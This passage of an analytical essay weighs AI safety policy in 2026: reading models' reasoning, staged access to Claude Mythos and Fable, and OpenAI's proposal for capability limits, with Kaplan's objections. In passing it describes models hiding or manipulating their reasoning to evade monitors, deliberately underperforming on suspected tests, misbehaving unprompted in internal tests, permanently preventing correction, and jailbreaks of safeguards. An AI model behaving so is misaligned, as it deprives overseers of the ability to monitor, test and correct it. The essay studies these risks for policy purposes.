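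It would also help to know whether developers can still see what their models are doing. Pachocki reported that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their reasoning. That reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. In the formula for warnings, this lowers s, the share of warnings that the developer notices.

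Christiano seems right that people can learn a good deal before the critical try, as they did from the incidents of 2026. But none of the models involved was capable enough to permanently prevent people from correcting it, so their record isn't enough to settle step 4. A developer could make the jump to such a model smaller by testing models that are each only slightly more capable than the last, but this requires control over the pace of progress as well as over release.

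### Staged access to dangerous abilities

A developer can also limit who uses a system while still learning about it. This works best against misuse. If one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack, 100 million users would include about 100 such people. With 10,000 users, the chance of including even one is about 1%, and checking applicants should reduce it further.

Restricting access also gives a developer less experience to learn from. With 10,000 times fewer users, the developer sees about 10,000 times fewer ordinary failures. Restricting access can still be worthwhile if the chosen users are unusually good at finding flaws, as security researchers are.

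In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The benefit was clearest at Mozilla, which could repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic and its partners also learned how well the model worked on real software, which a benchmark can't fully measure.

The restriction had drawbacks. Software maintainers outside the selected group couldn't use the model to check their own code. Independent researchers had less chance to test Anthropic's claims, and the company learned less about failures in everyday tasks. Selected partners also have little reason to behave like criminals, so their use reveals less about how attackers would try to defeat the safeguards. The head start lasts only until somebody else builds a comparable model, and Mozilla had not found every flaw by the time OpenAI's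 GPT-6 Cyber arrived that autumn.

By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This lets Anthropic learn from public use in most subjects while limiting the most dangerous abilities to users it has approved. Public users' attacks on Fable's safeguards also provide some of the evidence lost through the April restriction.

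But this arrangement depends heavily on those safeguards. Both products use the same model, so someone who fully jailbreaks Fable gets much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for users of Mythos. The split also gives little protection against a model that misbehaves on its own during internal tests, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

Developers can restrict access further by sharing only what the model produces. OpenAI mentioned this in 2025 as an option for models too risky to release. Firefox users already get a repaired browser without access to the model that found the flaws. This approach is promising for software patches, which engineers can check, but less so for a design that nobody understands, as Wentworth's example of the fusion generator shows.

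### Limits that developers must earn the right to pass

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed restricting how capable models may become. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of this number, so both fall as the model improves. Developers could agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

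Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they warned that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

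Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argued that the rules have to be shared because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and said that its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

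Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his figures, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
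|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

Kaplan's first objection was that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Second, a company could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

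Mowshowitz had also raised the first objection, and added that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into different units and train on different data. A fixed limit on computing power alone allows increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. 机器之心 reported a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less.

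凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan wanted to track three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but they may be easier for a model to distort, since a model that suspects a test could perform badly on purpose. Using both kinds of measure, as Kaplan suggested, makes sense because they fail in different ways.

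### How far this departs from learning by release

The proposal reverses the burden of proof that Brundage criticised in 2025. A developer near a limit would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before continuing. The limit would also apply to models that nobody outside the company uses, whereas iterative deployment mainly concerns how a company releases its models.

Below each limit, however, developers could keep releasing systems and learning from them, and that experience would presumably provide much of the confidence needed to loosen the limits. This approach is still far from MIRI's position, which is to wait until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Waiting also has drawbacks. Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training more capable models quickly was the need for defences against other dangerous AI, though he added that this must not become an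 excuse for recklessness.

Developers would also need to gather evidence about catastrophic failures without letting any happen. They can get some by planting dangerous actions in a controlled setting and checking whether the safeguards stop them. If a monitor catches all of 300 planted actions, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of actions like those. That estimate doesn't cover new kinds of actions that a more capable model might invent.

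Christiano's and OpenAI's arguments are strongest when the limits are close together, because safeguards that worked at one limit then have to hold only a little further. The farther apart the limits are, the closer each new system is to a first try. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how far apart they should be, and the measures available so far don't show how large a step is safe.
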